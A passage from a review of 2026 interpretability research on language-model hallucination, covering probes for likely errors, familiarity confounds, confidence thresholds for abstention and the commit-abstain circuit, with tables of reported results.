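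Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested ordinary questions on two models with 4 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, switching off the H-Neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while intervening on random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, switching off the H-Neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues take these small changes to confirm that the neurons affect behaviour. But removing a cause of false answers should not make a model less accurate unless it also makes the model abstain more. The researchers counted refusals as incorrect, so their figures cannot show whether some false answers became abstentions.

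They also found that the selected neurons were not unique. In Gemma, the activity of 19 of the 22 neurons correlated closely with that of neurons the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry similar information, the penalty tends to keep one of them almost arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets that only partly overlapped. H-Neurons are therefore probably a sample from a much broader pattern of activity.

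Gao's group has fairly good evidence that this pattern originates in pretraining. They trained the classifiers on chat models and applied them unchanged to the corresponding base models. The classifiers predicted errors better than chance in all six models and on all three sets of questions, with an AUROC above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. In most of the models, post-training also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. The evidence that over-compliance begins in pretraining is weaker, because the researchers changed the neurons' activity only in chat models.

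### Transfer to other questions

If a model had one general signal that its answer was wrong, a probe trained on trivia should also work on medicine or law. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this for H-Neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers in six domains and tried each classifier on the other domains. The table compares their averages with results from other studies.

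| Study | Training questions | AUROC on the same kind | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Trivia | 0.86 | Arithmetic 0.93, programming 0.69, maths word problems 0.62, story completion 0.61 |
| Obeso and colleagues, linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B | Long factual answers and trivia | 0.87 (long answers) | Medical questions 0.87, maths problems 0.86 |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | Trivia | 0.81 | Biomedical questions 0.87, web-search questions 0.72 |
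| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | Biomedical questions | 0.97 | Web-search questions 0.65, trivia 0.63 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Each of six domains | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Vaddi and Vaddi's cross-domain average is close to chance, and they conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in a model's neurons. But their domains include classifying the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. A wrong answer on these tasks is usually not a failure to recall a fact, so their result is weaker evidence about confabulation than about errors in general.

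Orgad and colleagues tested probes across ten sets of questions and tasks. Probes trained on one set could predict errors on another, but usually no better than a simple measure based on the probabilities the model gave to its answer tokens. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a type of skill. This is consistent with a model having checks for some kinds of claim and not for others.

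But poor transfer does not prove that the signals are separate, because a probe may rely on a peculiarity of its training questions and miss a signal common to all of them. More varied training often helps. When Kadavath's group trained on four kinds of task instead of trivia alone, the AUROC on maths word problems, which neither training set included, rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Obeso's group found that probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones did. When tested on long answers, the probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones.

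The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters, and it is hard to predict how well the probes would work on larger ones. In Obeso's comparison of five models, larger models were better at detecting invented details, but the details they invented were also harder to detect. When each model processed its own long answers, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and the linear probe's AUROC was 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B.

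## Do these internal signals track truth or only familiarity?

Models make more errors about obscure people than about famous ones, so a probe that detected only unfamiliar names would still predict many errors. To test whether probes detect more than this, researchers have separated errors about unfamiliar subjects from errors about familiar ones and compared the probes with classifiers given only the question.

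### "Tokyo" and "Chicago"

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Tokyo", it probably hasn't drawn on anything it learned about him. "Chicago" is also wrong, but a model that gives this answer probably has drawn on what it learned, because Obama lived and worked there for years and the two names often appear together.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, use this example to define two kinds of error. An associated hallucination, such as "Chicago", depends on what the model has stored about the subject, while an unassociated hallucination, such as "Tokyo", does not. They call a correct answer that comes from stored knowledge a factual association. They suspected that a model produces "Chicago" by the same steps as "Honolulu", so its activations would look much the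 same in both cases.

The researchers gave two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 unfinished sentences to complete with a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the final position, where the model produces the answer, to the person's name, and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. They classed an error as associated if the shift was at least as large as the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated if it was smaller. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

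Inside the model, the associated errors closely resembled correct answers. Their vectors at the person's name averaged about 99% of the length of those for correct answers, while the vectors for unassociated errors were shorter from the first layer on. The middle layers carried about as much information from the name to the final position for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors. When little information about the person arrives, the vector at the final position mostly reflects the wording of the sentence, which is the same for everyone. The vectors for unassociated errors therefore form a cluster that a probe can easily find.

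The researchers then tested several ways of detecting errors, each time comparing correct answers with only one kind of error. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the final position to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the final position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
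| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

In the last row, a count of page views, which requires no access to the model, detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe did. A probe could therefore detect those errors by measuring little more than how well known the person is. Neither page views nor answer probability detected associated errors better than chance.

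Measuring the consistency of five sampled answers also worked less well for associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones. A strong association concentrates the model's probability on a few answers, whether or not they are right, so the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

### Training a model to abstain

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to abstain. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, paired with refusals, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, paired with its original answers. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it had not learned to distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

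They then trained a separate copy on associated errors, and it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. The researchers think this is because these errors have no common pattern to learn. The vectors for unassociated errors lie close together, but each associated error reflects whatever the model has stored about a particular person.

### Why associated errors involve well-known people

Among the least-known people in the test, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the best-known, associated errors rose to 14% of answers. A model that has learned almost nothing about a person has no strong associations that could lead to an associated error. For a famous person, the early layers add many related names, places and dates to the residual stream, so a question about the person's father may produce the name of another relative or a colleague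 instead.

In some of these cases the model has also learned the right answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton did play with them, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. This may be because the model associates the label much more strongly with Clapton, although both men recorded for it.

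Tong and colleagues tested whether frequency can create such a preference by continuing to train three models on facts about 50 invented pairs of people. The people in each pair shared some facts, and the researchers varied how often the training text linked one of those facts to each person. The more often the text linked the fact to one person, the more the models favoured that person when a question mentioned the fact. The effect was large in Ministral 3 and small in Llama 3.2.

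Strong associations were about equally common behind right and wrong answers in these tests, so the strength of an association doesn't indicate an error. Changing the question worked better. This method removes the word or phrase that most influences the model's choice and asks again. If the first answer was wrong, the model often switches to the right one, whereas if it was right, the model usually becomes undecided. On questions about scientists where the model had shown it knew the relevant facts, the method detected errors with an AUROC of 0.910.

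The model has the knowledge it needs when it makes these errors, so they are not confabulations in the strict sense. But they show that an associated error can be detected even when the activations from a single run look like those for a correct answer. The method has to run the model again on an altered question, which a model does not do by itself when it answers.

### How much of the result comes from the sorting

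Cheang's group counted an error as associated only if it depended on the person's name at least as much as an average correct answer did. The researchers acknowledge that this criterion partly accounts for their finding that attention carries a lot of information from the name in these cases. They classed errors that depended on the name somewhat less as unassociated, so the two kinds of error may be less distinct than the grouping makes them appear. When the researchers trained and tested a probe on a mixture of both kinds, its AUROC was about 0.8.

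The sorting does not explain all the results. It did not use popularity, so the concentration of associated errors among well-known people is a separate finding. It also did not guarantee that abstention training would fail.

The evidence does not establish that models encode only how they recall knowledge and nothing about truth. The best probe separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.69, which is too low to rely on but well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Popularity cannot explain this result, but the wording of the questions might. For example, if the model made associated errors more often on questions about mothers than on questions about birth dates, a probe could score above 0.5 just by detecting which fact the question asked for.

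These probes also read the activations before the model had produced its answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that some signals of truthfulness depend on information passing from the question to the answer, while others come from the generated answer itself. A probe at the end of the question would miss the second kind, and Orgad's group found the strongest signal at the words of the answer. A better signal of truth may therefore exist, but it would appear only after the model had committed to an answer.

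### What the wording of a question gives away

Kazei built a benchmark, ConfabQA, to test how much probes learn from the model and how much from the question. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema, and it addresses two ways a probe can appear to detect knowledge when it does not.

One confound is the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. In tests that combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the cutoff, a probe can predict many errors just by detecting a recent date. ConfabQA therefore includes 153 obscure questions about earlier events, which the training text probably covered but a small model is likely to get wrong. One example is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). Qwen3-1.7B answered a third of the obscure questions correctly.

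The other problem is the rest of the wording, since some topics and types of question are harder than others. Kazei trained four classifiers that had no access to the model's activations. One used the words of the question, and another used simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned. The other two added the subject area and then a label for how difficult the question should be. He credited the probe only with its advantage over the best of the four, shown here in percentage points of accuracy:

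| What the probe predicts | Questions | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model abstains or answers wrongly | ConfabQA | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Whether the answer is correct | ConfabQA | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Whether the answer is correct | PopQA | 4.4 | not measured | 24.9 |
| Whether the answer is correct | TriviaQA | 9.6 | not measured | 21.3 |

PopQA and TriviaQA are existing sets of factual questions. For these, Kazei averaged over samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

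On ConfabQA, the probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B's answers were correct with 82.4% accuracy, but a classifier with no access to the model reached 80.0%. Much of what a probe seems to learn about a model's knowledge can therefore come from the question. For abstention, the activations of Qwen and Gemma contained clear information that was not in the question. The probe's advantage for Llama was small on ConfabQA because Llama abstained on 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, which made its behaviour easy to predict from the date. On PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe for abstention beat the wording classifiers by 18 and 25 points.

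Only Llama had a strong signal of correctness. Most of it remained when Kazei excluded the questions on which Llama abstained, so the probe was not just predicting abstention. When he trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than that guess on average. Model size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but had an advantage of only 5.8 points on PopQA.

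Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's post-training. Meta looked for questions that its Llama 3 models answered confidently but wrongly, and trained the models to decline them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Kazei's explanation is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it by changing only this part of the training.

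Llama's result is also weaker evidence of a truth signal than it looks, because Kazei's baselines do not control for familiarity. A classifier given only a question's words cannot reliably distinguish a celebrity's unusual name from that of someone almost unknown, but the model's activations contain that information, so familiarity could explain some of Llama's 25-point advantage. The obscure questions in ConfabQA would be a better test, but Llama got only 38 of them wrong, and its apparent 12-point advantage there was statistically consistent with zero.

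### Predicting one model's errors from another

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all the questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own.

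This might only mean that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, since their results matched on about 80% of the factual ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations now did better than a probe on the other model's in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. It had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew from there, as we would expect if it comes from the model retrieving facts from memory.

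This is good evidence of a small signal specific to each model. But the signal may track familiarity rather than truth, because models trained on different text will be familiar with different people.

A probe applied to the answer also needs a control for the answer's wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in ordinary text generation, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on the activations. The probes may be detecting hedges, length or other visible qualities. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Features of the question predicted correctness across different questions about as well as the activations did. But in comparisons between two answers to the same question, the activations still contained some signal of which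 was correct. The question's difficulty and its subject's fame cannot explain that signal, since they are the same for both answers.

### Steering the start of an answer

In Kazei's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B appears to abstain in response to recent dates rather than ignorance alone. All 147 of its abstentions came on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and most began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It answered 156 questions about earlier events incorrectly and did not abstain on any of them. Asked who was president of the United States from 1909 to 1913, it named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft. For the chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, it named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt. Roosevelt and Adenauer had held those offices earlier, so these errors seem to come from association.

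Kazei then steered the model by adding the direction that separated abstentions from wrong answers. He added it once, after the last layer at the last token of the question, just before the model began to reply. When the added vector was about 0.9 times as long as the existing activation vector, 97% of the replies that had been wrong opened with words typical of an abstention, but only 30% were abstentions. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. For example, Jacques Audiard directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, but the model named Luis Llosa before steering. After steering, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

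Forcing the model to begin its reply with "As", without changing its activations, had about the same effect, turning 37% of replies into abstentions. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens, and the model then continues from that opening as it normally would.

Pushing the model away from abstention made it attempt questions it had declined. At the strongest setting, 77% of its former abstentions became wrong answers, so this did not uncover hidden knowledge. It did not damage existing knowledge either, since 93% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Pushing the model towards abstention left only slightly more than half of its correct answers correct, and these often gave the right fact after a cautious opening.

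A direction that represented truth should do more than this. Kazei also steered along the direction that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. A strong push towards "correct" turned 17% of wrong answers into right ones, but so did an equally strong push towards "incorrect". The changes were concentrated in a few questions that the model had probably been close to answering correctly. Steering can change how likely a model is to open with a disclaimer, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as the name of a film's director.

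### Facts that are easy to guess

Whether a model answers also depends on the kind of fact the question asks for. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 3,000 questions about invented subjects. The models were more likely to make up an answer when the relation between subject and answer was close to linear.

A relation is linear in this sense if one simple formula converts the vector for any subject into a good approximation of the vector for its answer:

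ô = Ws + b

The formula predicts the answer's vector, ô, from the subject's vector, s, using a matrix W and a vector b that stay the same for every subject. The researchers fitted W and b to real examples of each relation. They then measured how much closer the prediction was to the right answer on new examples than the subject's own vector was. The score was 0.94 for the relation between a landmark and its country, and 0.62 for the relation between a company and its chief executive.

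A linear formula produces an output for any input. Given the vector for Tedoso Hall, a landmark that does not exist, it could still produce a vector close to those for countries, and one of the models placed the hall in the United States. No general formula can produce the name of a company's chief executive, so the model must have learned that fact separately. Across 15 relations, the correlation between a relation's linearity and its rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in the four models.

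Lu and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since they did not intervene in the models to test whether the linear structure causes the guesses. Another explanation is that some relations have only a few likely answers. There are far fewer countries than possible names for an executive, so a model can easily concentrate its probability on one country. They controlled for this and still found a link with linearity, but they could not fully separate linearity from the number of likely answers.

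Among the questions the models answered about real subjects, accuracy was also higher for linear relations. How easily a model produces an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it knows the answer. A country that the model produces easily is often correct for a real landmark, but it has no basis for the invented Tedoso Hall.

### Is familiarity good enough?

One reply to this evidence is that a check on knowledge can be useful without detecting truth directly. A smoke alarm is useful because smoke usually accompanies fire, and familiarity usually accompanies knowledge. In Cheang's test, five out of six of LLaMA-3-8B's errors were unassociated, and for the least-known people, 94% of its answers were unassociated errors. A model that abstained whenever a person was unfamiliar would have avoided most of its false answers while losing relatively few correct ones.

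Brzezinka trained his probes only to separate real names from invented ones, but they also predicted when the models would answer incorrectly about real people and places. Their AUROC was 0.76 in the largest Bielik model and 0.72 in the largest PLLuM model. Semantic entropy did only slightly better, at 0.81 and 0.78, even though it required five sampled answers to each question and the probes' signal is available before the answer begins.

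The reply works less well when a model recognises many names but knows few facts about them. A probe on Qwen3-14B separated real Polish names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86, but only 16% of the model's answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of the real names. The model would still have given a false answer about most of the real names that the probe scored as familiar.

When a subject is well known, familiarity cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, because it is high for both. Claude 3.5 Haiku made this kind of error about Andrej Karpathy's papers. Such errors may be more common in ordinary use than in Cheang's test, which drew its subjects from a database full of obscure people, because users presumably ask more often about famous ones. Requiring more familiarity before the model answers would not help, because it would block correct answers about moderately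 well-known people long before it blocked a wrong answer like "Chicago" for Obama.

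## Do models act on these signals, and why do they often answer anyway?

Signals of familiarity or likely error can prevent false answers only if they affect whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that several large chat models abstain more when they are less confident, at least when a test offers abstention as an option. But in other experiments, models answered many questions even though their activations contained signs that the questions had no answer.

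### A threshold on confidence

Kumaran's team at Google DeepMind turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. A question about who won an engineering award in 2010, for example, offered the winner, two other scientists and "Golden Gate". The experiment had four phases:

1. **Forced choice.** The model had to pick one of the four answers. The researchers took the probability it gave to its pick as its confidence, and rescaled this to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions.
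2. **Free choice.** They added a fifth option, abstaining, and checked whether confidence in the forced choice predicted when the model would take it.
3. **Steering.** They pushed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, towards high or low confidence.
4. **Instructed thresholds.** They told the model to answer only if it was more than, say, 70% confident, and varied this figure from 0% to 100%.

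They describe the results with a simple rule:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C)/τ)

Here C is the model's confidence, T is the threshold below which it usually abstains, and τ sets how gradually it shifts from abstaining to answering as C rises. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If C is 0.3, T is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, then (0.5 − 0.3)/0.1 = 2 and σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the model abstains 88% of the time. At a confidence of 0.7, it abstains 12% of the time. If τ is 0.2, which is close to GPT-4o's value, these figures become 73% and 27%.

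The rule describes behaviour, and the researchers make no claim about how a transformer would carry it out. It fits four models with very different thresholds:

| Model | Abstained when free to choose | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
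| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |

The 77% for GPT-4o is doubtful, because the coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues publish for their confidence-only model imply about 56%.

When GPT-4o could choose whether to answer, a 0.1 rise in its confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Hard questions might cause both low confidence and abstention, so the researchers also measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They used two other measures, one of the question's topic and wording and one of how closely Wikipedia search results matched the question. Confidence had at least nine times the effect of any of these measures.

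The instructed thresholds also changed how often the models abstained. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence in the forced choice still predicted which questions it would decline. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have 80% in the last column of the table, so all four abstained too readily. At first, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

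### How loose the link is

GPT-4o's abstentions were only loosely related to its confidence. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. These figures imply that it had correctly answered about 60% of the questions it later declined. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so declining only the questions it was least sure of would have raised its accuracy far more.

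The prompt probably caused some of the unnecessary abstentions. In it, the researchers warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The four remaining models therefore show how confidence guides abstention in models that already abstain fairly often. Training can set a model's threshold so low that it almost never abstains.

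Multiple choice is also an easier setting for a check than ordinary conversation, because the options include the right answer and abstaining takes a single token, just like answering. A user who asks where Tove Lindqvard grew up doesn't provide a list of towns or an "I don't know" option.

Steering gives the most direct evidence that the models use some internal signal. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They calculated the difference between its average activations on the two sets and added it to the residual stream, in one layer at a time. With the strongest steering towards low confidence, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions, compared with about 28% without steering and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The added vectors were at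 most 6% of the length of the residual stream vector, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had needed about twice its length to make Gemma 2 abstain reliably.

It is less clear that the signal was confidence. The researchers built the steering vector from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may represent a tendency to abstain for any reason. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least. By these figures, steering towards abstention removed about as many correct answers as wrong ones. If it had lowered confidence mainly where the model was likely to be wrong, it should have removed mostly wrong answers.

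Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the steering effect to a shift in the model's confidence and a quarter to a change in how the model used that confidence. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always picked the most likely option, so this measure is nearly the same thing as the choice it is supposed to explain.

### The commit-abstain margin

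In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions without multiple-choice options. Half of the questions were unanswerable. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions are ones nobody can answer, such as unsolved research problems. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they need several documents, one of which is missing.

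To measure which way a model leaned, the researchers looked at its scores for the first token of the reply. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unclear" and "I", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest score among answer tokens) − (highest score among abstention tokens)

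If "Yes" scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 12, the margin is 2 and the model begins an answer. If the margin is negative, it begins an abstention. In these unsteered models, the sign of the margin matched whether the complete reply was an answer or an abstention 97.6% of the time, although Kazei's steering experiments showed that a cautious opening can still lead to an answer.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so some information about answerability reaches the model's output. Yet the models began to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions (from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B). Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment" and regard it as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

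The models also declined about 29% of the answerable questions, so they were not simply too willing to answer. A stricter threshold would have prevented some unsupported answers but caused more unnecessary abstentions. The rates also depended on the kind of question. Models answered 39% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and 33% of those in KUQ, but only 10% of those in MuSiQue.

### Early commitment and late correction

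Every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could split the margin into contributions:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + …

Each v is one component's push, positive towards answering and negative towards abstaining, and κ covers the few terms that belong to no component. To find the components that matter most, they used a method called causal gating:

1. They attached an adjustable gate to each of about 80 promising components in a model. A gate at 1 lets the component's full output through, and a gate at 0 blocks it.
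2. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, leaving the model's own weights alone.
3. From there, they continued the adjustment twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.

Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close count as "commitment-promoting", and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open count as "abstention-promoting". Together they form the commit-abstain circuit, which typically contains about 5% of a model's heads and MLPs. Most of the other components had gates that closed when pushed to close and opened when pushed to open, which suggests that these components matter little.

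The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier. About 70% of the way through the layers, there had been an average of 2.5 of them for each abstention-promoting one. Over the first 80% of the layers, the total contribution moved towards answering, even on questions that the model later declined. On those questions, the total then fell sharply. On the unanswerable questions that the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to make the margin negative.

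For example, the researchers asked the smallest Llama model whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, a question labelled unanswerable in KUQ. An MLP about two-thirds of the way through the model raised the margin by 8.3. The MLP in the last layer lowered it by 2.7, but the final margin was still 7.9, and the model replied "Yes".

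This order is almost the reverse of Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model abstains by default and signs of knowledge suppress the abstention. The two accounts cover different models and rest on different measurements, so both may be right. Brzezinka's finding that late layers best predict abstention in Gemma-4-12B fits a late correction.

### Removing and amplifying components

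The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading. The gating method classifies a component by how its effect on the margin differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, and that effect can have the same direction for both. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps separate the two kinds of question.

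Removing the abstention-promoting components flipped 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. This average effect fits the components' name, but two models account for much of it, and in four of the ten models most flips were towards abstaining. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more, flipping 31.7% of decisions to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. It lowered the margin's average AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components therefore seem to carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, as well as any general push towards answering.

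The researchers also multiplied the components' outputs. At three times their normal strength, each group reduced one kind of error and increased the other:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting, ×3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting, ×3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The effects were no longer symmetrical at far greater strengths. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components a hundredfold or more nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions. But when the researchers amplified the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold, the models still answered about 26% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components are too weak to guarantee abstention.

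This is poor evidence for that conclusion. A component amplified a thousandfold dominates the residual stream and may well break the model. Any first token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, so a broken model would usually appear to be answering.

Better evidence comes from a small network that the researchers trained to decide when to abstain. Its inputs are the separate pushes of the circuit's components instead of their sum. Suppose two components push by +8 and −5 on one question and by +2 and +1 on another. The total is +3 both times, but the first pattern includes a strong push towards abstaining that can't be seen in the total. The network raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%, while a similar network that used randomly chosen components reached only 69.4%. It also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two sets of questions that were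 not used in training. So the models have information about answerability that they do not fully use when deciding whether to answer.

Most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The published averages imply that unsupported answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5% of unanswerable questions.

### Unanswerable questions and missing knowledge

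Some questions are unanswerable for everyone, while others have known answers that a particular model hasn't learned. Nobody can say who will win the Academy Award for Best Actor in 2050, and a model can tell this from the date in the question. Rod Steiger won it at the 1968 ceremony, but a model asked who won that year can't tell from the wording of the question whether it has learned the answer. To abstain correctly, it would need a signal about its own memory.

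Confabulation concerns missing knowledge, but Nguyen's group did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Their results therefore apply to confabulation only if models handle unanswerable questions and gaps in their own knowledge in similar ways. This is somewhat plausible because both can lead to "I don't know", but a model could easily have learned to recognise a question about the future without learning to recognise a gap in its memory.

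Some of the unanswerable questions also have reasonable replies. In one SQuAD 2.0 passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament after an election. The question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This corrects the mistake in the question, but Nguyen and colleagues count it as an unsupported answer.

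An informal 2026 experiment with Llama 3.1 8B found an even wider gap between what a probe can detect and what the model does. It used 3,369 questions from the SelfAware benchmark, of which 1,031 were unanswerable for reasons such as being subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe on layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

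But it also abstained on about 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. The answerable questions came from trivia collections and similar sources, and Llama had surely not learned all the answers, so some of these abstentions may have been correct. Hypothetical and philosophical questions invite discussion, and a chatbot that offers it has not necessarily made anything up. Much of the probe's accuracy may also come from detecting style, since trivia questions and speculative ones read very differently. The 24.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the model confabulates when it has forgotten a fact or never learned it.

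### Recognising an impossible question

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, avoided some of these problems by using questions that are unanswerable under the rules of mathematics or programming. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may reply that it is 0. They matched each kind of unanswerable question with similar answerable ones, so that a probe could not rely on the topic alone.

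In eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible from answerable questions before the reply began, with an average AUROC of 0.94. Difficulty does not explain this, because the same method scored only 0.61 when separating hard answerable questions from easy ones. The models still sometimes gave an ordinary answer to an impossible question, and they almost never declined outright. When a reply identified the problem, it usually described the expression as invalid or undefined, which is correct.

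The researchers then steered four of the models along this direction. In Mistral 7B, adding it made the model treat more answerable questions as invalid, by 33 to 35 percentage points more than a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model answer more of the impossible questions it had previously treated as invalid, by 38 to 44 points. The other models gave mixed results, and strong steering often garbled their text before it changed their decisions. The later layers can evidently respond to this direction, at least in some models and when the steering is strong.

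Du and Hu attribute the ordinary answers to a routing failure, in which the model represents the question as impossible but this information does not reliably reach whatever produces an abstention. They limit the claim to mathematics and code. When the answer to a question was missing from an accompanying passage, adding the same kind of direction changed behaviour by only 4 to 24 points. They could not properly test subtracting it because the models already hardly ever abstained on those questions.

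### Why a probe can find information the model does not use

A simplified model with only two activations shows how a probe can succeed while the model still answers. Let a measure how strongly the question calls for a city, and let u be 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is not. Suppose the model scores its possible first tokens like this:

score of "Uppsala" = 3a

score of "Sorry" = a + wu

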